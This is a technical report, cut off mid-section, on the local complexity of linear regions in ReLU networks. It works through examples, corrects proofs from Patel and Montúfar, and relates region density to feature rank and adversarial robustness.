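# Local complexity of linear regions in ReLU networks, feature learning and adversarial robustness

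## ReLU networks, linear regions and adversarial examples

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden neurons pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. It divides its input space into linear regions, and on each region it computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). Local complexity measures how densely the borders of these regions lie in the part of the input space where the data are. Patel and Montúfar (2025) introduced the measure in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. They argue that networks that learn low-dimensional features have lower local complexity, and that local complexity limits how steeply a network's output varies over the data. This steepness is related to adversarial robustness, a classifier's ability to give the same answer when someone makes a small, deliberately harmful change to the input.

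### A network small enough to write out

Each hidden neuron forms a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs, subtracts a bias $b$ and outputs $\max(0, z-b)$. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The neuron is on where $z$ exceeds $b$ and off elsewhere. Here is a network with one input $x$ and three hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\quad h_2=\max(0,2x-2),\quad h_3=\max(0,2x-4),\qquad N(x)=h_1-h_2+h_3.$$

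The neurons switch on at $x=0$, $x=1$ and $x=2$. The slope of $N$ jumps at these breakpoints, and $N$ is linear between them.

| Inputs | Activation pattern | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x<0$ | off, off, off | $0$ | $0$ |
| $0<x<1$ | on, off, off | $x$ | $1$ |
| $1<x<2$ | on, on, off | $2-x$ | $-1$ |
| $x>2$ | on, on, on | $x-2$ | $1$ |

The activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on. The three breakpoints separate four linear regions. Together they form the region boundary, the set of inputs where the network's gradient jumps. With two inputs, a first-layer neuron switches along a straight line instead of at a point. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an image from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, it switches along a flat 783-dimensional surface. Neurons in later layers receive signals that already have kinks, so their switching surfaces can bend where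 they cross those of earlier neurons.

A ReLU network can apply the same affine function to two inputs with different activation patterns. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in the literature. One of their example networks has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two layers of three neurons, and computes $\max(-y,\min(0,-x))$. Seven activation patterns occur, five over areas of the plane and two only along half-lines, but the function has only three affine pieces.

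Patel and Montúfar treat activation regions and linear regions as the same thing. They assume that neighbouring activation regions always have different slopes, and say that this fails only for a set of parameters of measure zero. This claim is slightly too strong, because if an entire layer is off over some area, the output is constant there however many earlier neurons switch, and a small change to the weights does not undo this. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) give this example in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. The exception hardly matters in wide networks, since a randomly initialized layer of $n$ neurons is entirely off at a given input with probability $2^{-n}$, according to Özkan and Hirsch (2026) in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*.

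### Gradients, rank and steepness

The input gradient of a neuron, or of the output, is the vector of its derivatives with respect to the inputs. It is constant inside each region. In the two-input example, the output equals $-x$ wherever $x>0$ and $y>x$, so its input gradient there is $(-1,0)$.

The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix whose rows are the input gradients of all its neurons, taken before the ReLU. The weight matrices that Stargalla and colleagues print for their example give, for the second layer in two different areas of the plane,

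$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\ (x>0,\ y>x),\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\ (x<0,\ y<0).$$

Input steps of length one form a circle, which the Jacobian turns into an ellipse. The singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes. For the matrix on the left, they are about 1.62 and 0.62. For the one on the right, a unit step in $y$ moves the layer's output by $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ and a step in $x$ does not move it, so the singular values are about 1.41 and 0. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which is 2 on the left and 1 on the right. So where $x$ and $y$ are both negative, the layer loses one of its two input directions. This is what Patel and Montúfar mean by "low-dimensional features".

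A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a ReLU network with a single output, it equals the length of the longest input gradient in any region. The three-neuron network has a constant of 1. Multiplying its output weights by 5 raises the constant to 5 but doesn't move any breakpoints, so any link between region density and steepness has to account for the size of the weights.

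### Why researchers counted regions

Researchers first counted linear regions to compare what different architectures can express, since a function with more pieces can follow a more complicated target. A network with a single hidden layer of $n_1$ neurons on $n_0$ inputs has at most $\sum_{j=0}^{n_0}\binom{n_1}{j}$ regions, by a classical result about how hyperplanes divide space. For one input, this maximum is $n_1+1$. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks*, showed that deep networks can have asymptotically many more regions than shallow ones with the same number of neurons.

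Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, sharpened this with a construction that folds the input space. The three-neuron network above is an example. It maps each of the intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 onto the interval from 0 to 1, like folding a strip of paper, so whatever the next layer computes on the folded strip appears three times in the original input. Feeding $3N(x)$ into a second copy of the network produces nine pieces between 0 and 3 with six neurons, while a single layer of six could produce at most seven on the whole line.

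For $L$ layers with widths $n_i\ge n_0$, let $k_i$ be $n_i/n_0$ rounded down, and let $S$ be the most regions that a single layer of $n_L$ neurons could produce by the classical formula above. The construction proves that the maximum for the whole network is at least

$$(k_1k_2\cdots k_{L-1})^{n_0}\cdot S.$$

A ReLU network with one input and five layers of three neurons can have $3^4\cdot4=324$ linear regions, compared with 16 for a single layer of fifteen neurons. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, but a network with $N$ neurons cannot have more than $2^N$, because each neuron is either on or off.

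These results concern the best possible choice of weights, and such choices are fragile. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases of a known network that computes a sawtooth function with $2^n$ teeth using only $3n+4$ neurons. Most of the teeth disappeared. Hanin and Rolnick also proved that in a randomly initialized network, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of neurons, however the neurons are arranged in layers.

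Intuitively, each neuron adds a roughly constant number of breakpoints at ordinary initialization. A neuron adds a breakpoint wherever its weighted sum $z(x)$ crosses the level $b$. To cross a randomly placed level many times, $z$ would have to swing up and down over a wide range, which takes steeper slopes than an ordinary initialization produces. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner, 2025) proves that the constant is 1 for networks with one input and very wide layers, counting breakpoints on the whole line.

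With more inputs the number of neurons acquires an exponent. In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick consider random parameters for which the neurons' gradients and the densities of the biases stay bounded. In any sufficiently large cube, the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume is then at most

$$\frac{(T\cdot\#\text{neurons})^{n_0}}{n_0!},$$

where the constant $T$ depends on those two bounds. Depth does not appear. The theorem needs at least as many neurons as inputs; with fewer, all that remains is $2^{\#\text{neurons}}$. A network with 96 neurons on MNIST's 784 inputs falls in this second case, where the theorem is of little help. For a count over the whole space, as opposed to a density, Hanin and Rolnick offer only a heuristic, with $T$ replaced by 1.

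Their experiments agree with the heuristic where the regions can be counted. For networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, the heuristic predicts $96^2/2=4608$ regions, and the networks had close to that many before training. Training them to memorize random labels for points in the plane, a task where having many regions helps, raised the count by only a small constant factor.

### What a global count leaves out

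Counting the regions over the whole input space does not show where they are. Multiplying every bias in the three-neuron network by 10 moves the breakpoints from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 10 and 20. The network still has four regions, but if the data lie between 0.5 and 2.5, the number of breakpoints among them drops from two to zero. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, in general, rescaling all biases by the same factor stretches or shrinks the whole partition without changing the number of regions.

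Location already matters before training. For one input, Kogan and colleagues derive the density of a neuron's switching points at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ of a wide random network, with $\sigma_b$ the standard deviation of the biases at initialization:

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\ell}\,\sigma_b}{\pi\,(2t^2+\ell\sigma_b^2)}.$$

In the first layer with $\sigma_b=1$, breakpoints are 19 times as dense at $t=0$ as at $t=3$. The same network would therefore compute very different functions on two datasets in different parts of the input space.

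Training moves the boundaries unevenly. Özkan and Hirsch trained networks on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, a medical classification dataset, and counted how often hidden neurons switch along straight segments through the input space. After training, there were fewer switches along segments within a class and more along segments between classes. These changes would at least partly cancel in a single total. The dataset is small, and larger experiments are needed to show how general the pattern is.

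Even the total number of linear regions is usually infeasible to compute. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard for all six definitions of a linear region, even with one hidden layer, so no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Local complexity, the density of region boundaries around the data, is more relevant and easier to estimate.

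### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that the network misclassifies it. The standard way to find one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's output is.

Suppose a classifier answers "positive" where its output $f$ is above zero, and that it computes $f=2x_1-3x_2-0.2$ around the input $(0.5,0.2)$, whose correct label is positive. At that input, $f=0.2$. An attacker may change each coordinate by at most 0.1. The gradient of $f$ is $(2,-3)$, and the loss rises as $f$ falls, so a PGD step of size 0.05 lowers $x_1$ by 0.05 and raises $x_2$ by 0.05. At the new point, $(0.45,0.25)$, the output is $-0.05$ and the classifier is wrong. If a step leaves the permitted box, PGD projects the point back to the nearest point inside it. With a limit of 0.03,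 the projection would have moved the point to $(0.47,0.23)$, where $f=0.05$ and the classifier is still correct. A change of at most $\epsilon$ per coordinate can lower this $f$ by at most $5\epsilon$, so the attack needs $\epsilon$ above 0.04. If the function were half as steep with the same output at the starting point, the attack would need $\epsilon$ above 0.08.

When the box spans several linear regions, the gradient changes abruptly from one region to the next. PGD takes many steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Failing to find an adversarial example this way does not prove that the box contains none.

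In the paper with the sawtooth experiment, Hanin and Rolnick proposed the distance from a typical input to the nearest region boundary as a rough lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, because two inputs in the same region are unlikely to receive different classes. This can fail when the slope inside a region is large compared with the margin. In the numerical example above, the attack changed the class for this reason without leaving the piece on which $f$ is affine, so having few boundaries near an input does not by itself protect against attack.

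### Feature learning, grokking and neural collapse

Feature learning is training in which the hidden representations change substantially. In lazy training, the weights stay near their starting values. A single neuron $v\max(0,wx-\beta)$ has its breakpoint at $\beta/w$. With $\beta=1$, a lazy change of $w$ from 1 to 1.01 shifts the breakpoint from 1 to 0.99, while a change to $w=2$ shifts it to 0.5. A lazy network can still fit its data because tiny changes in many neurons add up in the output, but its linear regions barely move. Patel and Montúfar note that the regions move substantially outside the lazy regime, and that some networks end up with only a few regions.

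Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen data long after the network has fitted its training data almost perfectly. Patel and Montúfar also use the word for late gains in robustness. One explanation is that the network learns suitable representations only late in training, and several studies that Patel and Montúfar cite find that these representations are low-dimensional.

Neural collapse also occurs in the last phase of training. The last-layer features of inputs from the same class converge until their variance is close to zero. Patel and Montúfar interpret this as a sign that the learned function is flat around the data. This is plausible but does not follow from the definition, because features can be similar at separate training points even if the gradient at each point is large.

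Patel and Montúfar developed their theory to study how representation learning relates to the distribution of linear regions. From known bounds on region counts, they expected networks with low-dimensional features to have fewer regions. They also asked whether the density of regions near the data can be connected to a network's robustness. This question came from experiments by Humayun and co-authors, in which that density fell late in training while robustness rose.

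## Defining and computing the density of linear regions

Local complexity (LC) is the expected number of breakpoints per unit length around typical data for a network with one input, and the expected length of boundary between linear regions per unit area for a network with two. The definition includes small random shifts of the network's biases, and the expectation is over these shifts.

### The definition

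Patel and Montúfar start from a network with given weights and biases, for example one that has just finished training. They add independent Gaussian noise to the bias $\beta_i$ of every hidden neuron, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ throughout:

$$b_i=\beta_i+\delta_i,\qquad \delta_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The region boundary $\mathcal B$ is now a random set, because it shifts with the biases. Around an input $x$ they take a ball $D_\epsilon(x)$ of radius $\epsilon$ and compute the average volume of boundary inside it. They divide this by the volume of the ball and let the radius shrink to zero:

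$$f(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{\mathbb E\left[\mathrm{vol}_{n_0-1}\big(\mathcal B\cap D_\epsilon(x)\big)\right]}{\mathrm{vol}_{n_0}\big(D_\epsilon(x)\big)}.$$

Here $n_0$ is the number of inputs. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the input space, so its "volume" is a number of points for $n_0=1$, a length for $n_0=2$ and a surface area for $n_0=3$. LC is the average of this density over the data distribution $p$:

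$$\mathrm{LC}=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}[f(x)].$$

Without the noise, the limit would be useless because $f(x)$ would be infinite on the boundary, where the ratio grows like $1/\epsilon$, and zero everywhere else, where a small enough ball around $x$ contains no boundary. The random shifts spread the boundary out into a smooth density.

Patel and Montúfar have other reasons for working with an expectation. Locating the boundary at fixed parameters means solving $z_i(x)=\beta_i$ for every neuron $i$, where $z_i$ is the neuron's weighted sum. They note, citing examples from algebraic geometry, that expected numbers of solutions are often easier to handle than the solutions themselves. Counting regions exactly is harder still. Stargalla and colleagues prove that for networks with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one linear region is NP-hard. A count at a single parameter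 setting can also depend on details that a tiny perturbation destroys, such as the teeth of the sawtooth network.

Patel and Montúfar add noise only to the biases because changing a bias shifts a neuron's boundary without rotating it, while changing the weights does both. To see whether this choice matters, they trained a network with two inputs to reproduce a greyscale picture of a rabbit and mapped $f$ over the plane. The maps looked similar whether the noise was on the biases alone or on both weights and biases. This is a visual comparison of one small network, so it is weak evidence for large ones.

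LC measures the density of boundaries between linear regions, and its relation to the number of regions is simple only when the input is one-dimensional. For data uniform on an interval, the expected number of regions is one plus the product of LC and the interval's length. In two dimensions, the same total boundary length can produce different numbers of regions. Ten vertical lines across a unit square have a total length of 10 and make 11 regions, while five vertical and five horizontal lines have the same total length and make 36.

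Hanin and Rolnick had studied the volume of boundary inside a fixed bounded set, divided by the volume of the set, for networks with all weights and biases drawn at random. At ordinary initialization, the expected density is roughly proportional to the number of neurons, as is the number of regions along a line. Their general formula holds for almost any distribution of parameters, but evaluating it requires information about gradients and pre-activations that is available only at initialization. Patel and Montúfar instead keep the weights fixed, let each bias vary only around its actual value, and give more weight to boundary where there are more data. LC can therefore differ between two trained networks with the same architecture, and between two datasets for the same network.

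### One neuron

Take a network with one input and one hidden neuron, $N(x)=v\max(0,wx-b)$. Its only breakpoint is at $b/w$. The interval from $x-\epsilon$ to $x+\epsilon$ contains the breakpoint when $b$ lies between $w(x-\epsilon)$ and $w(x+\epsilon)$, which is a range of length $2\epsilon|w|$. If $\rho$ is the Gaussian density of the noisy bias, with mean $\beta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then the probability of this is about $2\epsilon|w|\rho(wx)$ for small $\epsilon$. Dividing by the length of the interval gives

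$$f(x)=|w|\,\rho(wx).$$

The factor $|w|$ comes from the change of variable between biases and inputs. When $|w|$ is large, $wx$ covers a wide range of possible bias values over a short interval of $x$, so the breakpoint, if it is nearby, is more likely to fall in that interval.

Patel and Montúfar leave this case in symbols, and the numerical examples in what follows are new calculations, not theirs. Let $w=2$, $\beta=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$. The breakpoint is at 0.5 on average, and its position varies with standard deviation $\sigma/|w|=0.05$. The density there is

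$$f(0.5)=2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\cdot0.1}\approx7.98.$$

If the data are uniform on $[0,1]$, the breakpoint almost certainly falls in that interval, and LC is about 1. If they are uniform on $[0.6,1.6]$, the breakpoint falls in the interval only if it shifts by at least two standard deviations, and LC is about 0.023. If they are uniform on $[0.45,0.55]$, the breakpoint falls in the interval with probability 0.68, and dividing by the interval's length of 0.1 gives an LC of about 6.8.

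LC is measured per unit of input, so its value depends on the units. If we rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range 0 to 255 and divide the first-layer weights by 255, the classifier's output for each image stays the same, but its LC becomes 255 times smaller.

### The co-area formula

With more inputs, the norm of the neuron's input gradient, $\|\nabla z(x)\|$, replaces $|w|$. For example, a first-layer neuron with $z(x)=3x_1+4x_2$ and $\beta=3.5$ has as its boundary a line through the center of the unit square. The gradient $(3,4)$ has norm 5, so raising the bias by a small amount $t$ moves the line sideways by $t/5$, and a piece of the line of length $\ell$ sweeps out an area of $\ell t/5$. The length times the change in bias, $\ell t$, is therefore 5 times the swept area.

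The co-area formula is the general version of this relation. For a Lipschitz function $z$ and an integrable function $g$ on a bounded set $K$,

$$\int_K g(x)\,\|\nabla z(x)\|\,dx=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(\int_{K\cap\{z=t\}}g\;d\mathrm{vol}_{n_0-1}\right)dt.$$

On the right, the inner integral runs over the level surface of inputs where $z(x)=t$, and the outer integral runs over all levels $t$. If $g(x)=\rho(z(x))$, then $g$ equals $\rho(t)$ on that surface, so the right-hand side is the average volume of the neuron's boundary inside $K$ when the bias has density $\rho$. The left-hand side is an ordinary integral over inputs, so we can compute it without finding the surface.

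For the line in the unit square, with uniform data, LC is $5\,\mathbb E[\rho(3x_1+4x_2)]$. The weighted sum $3x_1+4x_2$ has a constant probability density of $1/4$ between 3 and 4, and with $\sigma=0.1$ the noisy bias almost never leaves that range, so LC is $5/4$. The line crosses the square from $(0,0.875)$ to $(1,0.125)$. Its length inside the square is 1.25, which agrees with the formula.

### The formula for a whole network

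Patel and Montúfar extend this to networks of any depth in their Theorem 2:

$$\mathrm{LC}=\sum_i\mathbb E_{x,b}\Big[\|\nabla z_i(x)\|\;\rho_i(z_i(x))\;\mathbf 1\{\text{neuron }i\text{ reaches the output at }x\}\Big].$$

The sum runs over all hidden neurons, and $\rho_i$ is the Gaussian density of the noisy bias $b_i$. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A neuron reaches the output when some path from it to the output passes only through neurons that are on (Patel and Montúfar call such a neuron "good at $x$"). Neurons in the last hidden layer always reach the output.

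The proof follows an earlier one by Hanin and Rolnick. It first splits the boundary into pieces that each belong to a single neuron. The output of a ReLU network is, up to a constant, a sum over all paths from an input coordinate to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every neuron on it is on, and zero otherwise. Near an input where no neuron that reaches the output is exactly at its threshold, the set of contributing paths stays the same, so the function is affine there. Crossing the threshold of a neuron that does reach the output leads into a different activation region, where the slope is different by assumption. With random biases, the boundaries of two neurons overlap only in sets of zero $(n_0-1)$-dimensional volume, like the crossing point of two lines, so the volume of the whole boundary is the sum of the volumes of the pieces.

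For each neuron, Patel and Montúfar then hold all other biases fixed and apply the co-area formula to the neuron's own bias, taking $g$ to be $\rho_i(z_i(x))$ times the indicator. They average over the other biases, which gives the expected volume of that neuron's piece inside the ball as an integral over the ball. This averaging also makes the integrand continuous, so dividing by the ball's volume and shrinking the ball to a point gives the integrand's value at the centre. Finally, they average over the data.

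The theorem appears in the paper with an "approximately equal" sign, but the proof uses equalities throughout. Equality does hold, provided that one evaluates the indicator with neuron $i$ exactly at its own threshold. This matters because whether later neurons are on can depend on what neuron $i$ passes to them. Consider the two-layer network

$$N(x)=\max\big(0,\ \max(0,x-b_1)-b_2\big),\qquad\beta_1=0,\ \beta_2=0.1,\ \sigma=0.1.$$

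This function is flat and then rises with slope 1, so it has exactly one breakpoint for any values of the noise. If $b_2$ is negative, which happens with probability 0.16, the breakpoint comes from the first-layer neuron. Otherwise it comes from the second-layer neuron. The expected total is therefore 1. Read literally, however, the printed formula requires drawing $b_1$ at random when checking whether the second neuron is on. This raises the first neuron's contribution from 0.16 to 0.34 and the total to 1.18.

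In wide networks the indicator has little effect because it is almost always 1. A neuron fails to reach the output only if some later layer is entirely off. Patel and Montúfar use a result of Hanin and Rolnick to show that, at initialization, the expected number $B$ of neurons that fail is at most $NL\,2^{-n}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons, $L$ the number of layers including the output and $n$ the smallest width. With four hidden layers, this bound is below $10^{-56}$ for 200 neurons per layer and about 0.2 for 10 neurons per layer. In the wider of two networks trained on MNIST, they measured $B=0$ throughout training. They omit the indicator when estimating LC, which can only raise the estimate.

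The formula should treat connections of weight zero as missing, because counting them can add boundary where the function has no kink. In the two-input example of Stargalla and colleagues, the neuron that computes $x$ has a single nonzero outgoing weight, and the neuron it connects to is off for $y<0$. Another neuron in that layer is on, so a path exists if connections of weight zero are counted. The formula would then add boundary along the line $x=0$, $y<0$, even though the function equals $-y$ on both sides of it. Hanin and Rolnick do not face this problem because their weights are random and never exactly zero. It could arise after pruning, which sets many weights of a trained network to zero.

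The formula also relates LC to the distance between data points and region boundaries. If no other boundary lies between them, the distance from $x$ to a neuron's boundary is $|z_i(x)-b_i|/\|\nabla z_i(x)\|$. The probability that this distance is below a small number $r$ is about $2r\|\nabla z_i(x)\|\rho_i(z_i(x))$, which is $2r$ times the neuron's term in the sum. So a typical data point lies within $r$ of some region boundary with probability at most about $2r\cdot\mathrm{LC}$. Hanin and Rolnick use a similar argument to show that, at initialization, the average distance to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons.

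### What the noise level does

For a neuron in the first layer, the term in the formula is $\|w\|\,\mathbb E_x[\rho(w\cdot x)]$, which is $\|w\|$ times a kernel density estimate. The estimate counts the data points whose weighted sums lie near the threshold $\beta$, with a weight that falls off as a Gaussian of width $\sigma$. Because a dataset is finite and almost no boundary passes exactly through a data point, the noise level determines how close a point must be to contribute much. In the input space, this distance is $\sigma/\|w\|$, so it differs between neurons. Neurons in deeper layers are also affected by the noise in earlier layers. For example, in the two-layer network above, when $b_2$ is positive the breakpoint is at $b_1+b_2$, so both noise terms move it.

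Patel and Montúfar used $\sigma=0.05$ for their map of the rabbit network and compared it with maps for 0.025 and 0.1. They didn't derive $\sigma$ from the data or the weights. The right noise level depends on how large the weights are, which is partly arbitrary in a ReLU network.

### One function, several local complexities

Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias of a ReLU neuron by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this. The network still computes the same function, but noise of a fixed size is now ten times smaller relative to the bias. The table, calculated for this report, shows the effect on the single neuron with $\sigma=0.1$.

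| $w$ | $\beta$ | $v$ | Spread of the breakpoint | Highest density | LC, data on $[0,1]$ | LC, data on $[0.6,1.6]$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.798 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 7.98 | 1.00 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 79.8 | 1.00 | about $10^{-89}$ |

All three rows describe the function $\max(0,2x-1)$. For data on $[0.6,1.6]$, its LC can be 0.41 or practically zero, depending on how the network is parameterized. For data on $[0,1]$, the LC changes only mildly, because once the breakpoint's spread is small compared with the interval, the breakpoint almost certainly falls among the data, and reducing the spread further has no effect.

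As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the scale of the weights usually stops mattering. LC then approaches the integral of the data density over the region boundary, which in the example is 1 for data on $[0,1]$ and 0 for data on $[0.6,1.6]$. Even in this limit, LC can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, two neurons can compute the identity function as $x=\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, which has no breakpoints because the kinks of the two neurons cancel at $x=0$. Noise on the biases separates the kinks, and for data uniform on $[-0.5,0.5]$ LC is 2 however small the noise is. This could be defended as intended, since the definition is supposed to ignore fragile coincidences, but it means that LC describes a network with particular parameters and only loosely the function it computes.

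The table implies that LC can change during training even if no boundary moves. If the weights of early layers grow, LC can fall for data that lie away from the boundaries. It can also rise if the boundaries run through the data and the spread was large to begin with. One remedy would be to make each neuron's noise proportional to the average length of its input gradient in the unperturbed network. Rescaling would then change the noise and the bias by the same factor, leaving LC the same. The remedy is this report's suggestion, and it changes the definition of LC, so bounds proved for the original measure would not carry over unchanged.

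### Bounds from the gradients

The formula contains both the gradients and the positions of the pre-activations relative to the biases. To connect LC with rank and total variation, Patel and Montúfar need bounds that contain only the gradients, which they obtain in their Corollary 3. A Gaussian density is never higher than at its centre, where it equals $C_{\text{bias}}=1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$, and the indicator is at most 1. Therefore

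$$\mathrm{LC}\le C_{\text{bias}}\sum_i\mathbb E\,\|\nabla z_i(x)\|.$$

For the single neuron, the upper bound on LC is $|w|/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$, the same as the highest density in the table. From the $w=2$ row to the $w=20$ row, the bound rises from 7.98 to 79.8, while LC for data on $[0.6,1.6]$ drops from 0.023 to about $10^{-89}$. A high bound is therefore no evidence of a high LC, although a low bound does guarantee a low LC.

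For a first-layer neuron, the bound doesn't depend on the data, because the gradient is the same everywhere. Patel and Montúfar plotted the summed gradient norms over the plane for the rabbit network and found that the plot still strongly resembled the structure of the regions. But the gradients of deeper neurons are nearly constant inside a region and change from one region to the next, so the plot would show the outlines of the regions whether or not its values were high at the boundaries.

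The lower bound is more delicate. For any $\eta>0$, Patel and Montúfar prove a bound of the form

$$\mathrm{LC}\ge c_\eta\sum_i\mathbb E\,\|\nabla z_i(x)\|-\bar\xi_\eta-B\,C_{\text{grad}}\,C_{\text{bias}},\qquad c_\eta=C_{\text{bias}}\,e^{-\eta^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $C_{\text{grad}}$ is an upper bound on the input gradients of all neurons. The term with $B$ accounts for neurons that don't reach the output, and is negligible in wide networks. To get the rest, one keeps only the cases in which a pre-activation lies within $\eta$ of the bias $\beta_i$. There the Gaussian density is at least $c_\eta$. The correction $\bar\xi_\eta$ pays for the cases left out. By Markov's inequality, the probability that $z_i$ is farther than $\eta$ from $\beta_i$ is at most $\mathbb E[(z_i-\beta_i)^2]/\eta^2$, so one can take

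$$\bar\xi_\eta=\frac{c_\eta\,C_{\text{grad}}}{\eta^2}\sum_i\mathbb E\big[(z_i(x)-\beta_i)^2\big].$$

The paper's proof instead measures the distance from the noisy bias $b_i$, although the density is centred on $\beta_i$. It also bounds $\mathbb E[(z_i-b_i)^2]$ by $\mathbb E[z_i^2]+\mathbb E[b_i^2]$, but this bound fails when $z_i$ and $b_i$ tend to have opposite signs. Measuring from $\beta_i$, as above, corrects both steps and keeps the form of the result.

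The paper's expression for $C_{\text{grad}}$ also needs a correction. Patel and Montúfar take the largest singular value of the products $W_\ell\cdots W_1$ of the weight matrices, maximized over the layers $\ell$. This ignores that some ReLUs can be off while others are on. Suppose two first-layer neurons compute $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,x-1)$, and a neuron in the next layer weights them with $10$ and $-10$. Its slope between 0 and 1 is 10. But $W_2W_1=10-10=0$, and the largest singular value of $W_1$ is $\sqrt2$, so the expression gives 1.41. Multiplying the largest singular values of the individual matrices gives a valid constant, here 20. In deep networks that product can be far larger than any gradient that occurs, which makes the correction terms larger.

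Patel and Montúfar correctly remark that $\bar\xi_\eta$ becomes small compared with $c_\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, but $c_\eta$ also becomes very small as $\eta$ grows. They estimate the lower bound in an experiment on total variation with $\eta=1$ and a map whose noise level is $\sigma=0.05$, which makes the exponential factor $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$. A small $\eta$ avoids this tiny factor, but then the correction, which contains $1/\eta^2$, exceeds the main term and the bound is negative.

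Comparing the two terms shows when a useful intermediate value of $\eta$ exists. No gradient is longer than $C_{\text{grad}}$, so the main term can exceed the correction only if $\eta$ is larger than the root-mean-square distance between the pre-activations and their biases, taken over all neurons and data. The exponential factor is then at most $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is this distance in units of $\sigma$. For $d=5$, this is less than $4\times10^{-6}$. The lower bound is therefore informative only if the typical pre-activation is within a few noise standard deviations of its bias.

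The single neuron with $w=2$, $\beta=1$ and data uniform on $[0,1]$ shows what this costs. The root-mean-square distance is $\sqrt{1/3}\approx0.58$. With $\sigma=0.1$, the best choice of $\eta$ is about 0.59, and it gives a lower bound of roughly $10^{-8}$ for an LC of 1. With $\sigma=1$, the best choice is $\eta=1$, and the bounds become

$$0.32\le\mathrm{LC}\approx0.68\le0.80.$$

These bounds are good, but the breakpoint now has a spread of 0.5, half the width of the data, so LC gives little information about its location. If the noise is small enough for LC to locate the boundaries, the lower bound becomes nearly uninformative, at least when most pre-activations are far from their thresholds.

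The corresponding lower bound of Hanin and Rolnick for random networks has the same weakness, because it uses the minimum of the bias density over a range that must cover typical pre-activations. In their MNIST experiments, the initial biases had a standard deviation of 0.001. If the range of pre-activations extended only to 0.1, the Gaussian factor would be $e^{-5000}$. Yet the networks they measured had about one region per neuron along a line through the input space, so the lower bound can be close to zero even when there is a large amount of boundary.

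## Proofs linking low-dimensional features to lower region density

Patel and Montúfar use the gradient bounds on local complexity (LC) to relate it to the dimension of a network's features, which they measure by local rank (LR), the average rank of a layer's Jacobian. Their Theorem 5 gives an upper bound on each of LC and LR in terms of the other. Both halves of the published proof contain mistakes that can be repaired, but the repaired theorem gives a reason to expect few region boundaries at low rank only if the layer's largest singular value does not grow as its rank falls.

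### Local rank

Let $\mathbf z_l(x)$ be the vector of pre-activations in layer $l$, and $J_x\mathbf z_l$ its Jacobian. The local rank of the layer is

$$\mathrm{LR}_l=\mathbb E_{x,b}\big[\operatorname{rank}(J_x\mathbf z_l(x))\big],$$

where the average runs over the data and over the same small random shifts of the biases as in LC. The rank counts the independent input directions to which the layer still responds near $x$.

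In the two-input example of Stargalla and colleagues, the second layer's singular values were 1.62 and 0.62 in one area of the plane (rank 2), and 1.41 and 0 in another (rank 1). If half the data lie in each area and the noise on the biases is negligible, the local rank is the average, $(2+1)/2=1.5$.

Exact rank counts a singular value of 0.0001 the same as a singular value of 1. Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024), who introduced local rank in *Learning to Compress*, point out that matrices without full rank form a set of measure zero. In a ReLU network the exact rank drops where enough neurons are off, as in the example, but hardly ever because some singular values have become small. Both papers therefore work mostly with an approximate rank. For a threshold $\epsilon>0$, $\operatorname{rank}_\epsilon(A)$ is the number of singular values of $A$ that are at least $\epsilon$, and $\mathrm{LR}^\epsilon_l$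 is its average. With $\epsilon=1$, the example has one singular value of at least 1 in each area, so $\mathrm{LR}^1=1$.

Like LC, the approximate rank depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 doesn't change the exact rank of its layer, but it can raise a singular value above the threshold $\epsilon$. A value of $\epsilon$ is therefore meaningful only relative to the size of the gradients.

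### Jacot's two ranks for nonlinear functions

In *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, Jacot (2022) uses the rank of the Jacobian to study which functions very deep networks are biased toward. The Jacobian rank of a piecewise linear function is the highest rank of its Jacobian at any input. Jacot compares it with the bottleneck rank, the smallest $k$ for which the function can be computed in two piecewise linear stages with only $k$ numbers passing between them. For a linear map, both equal the ordinary rank.

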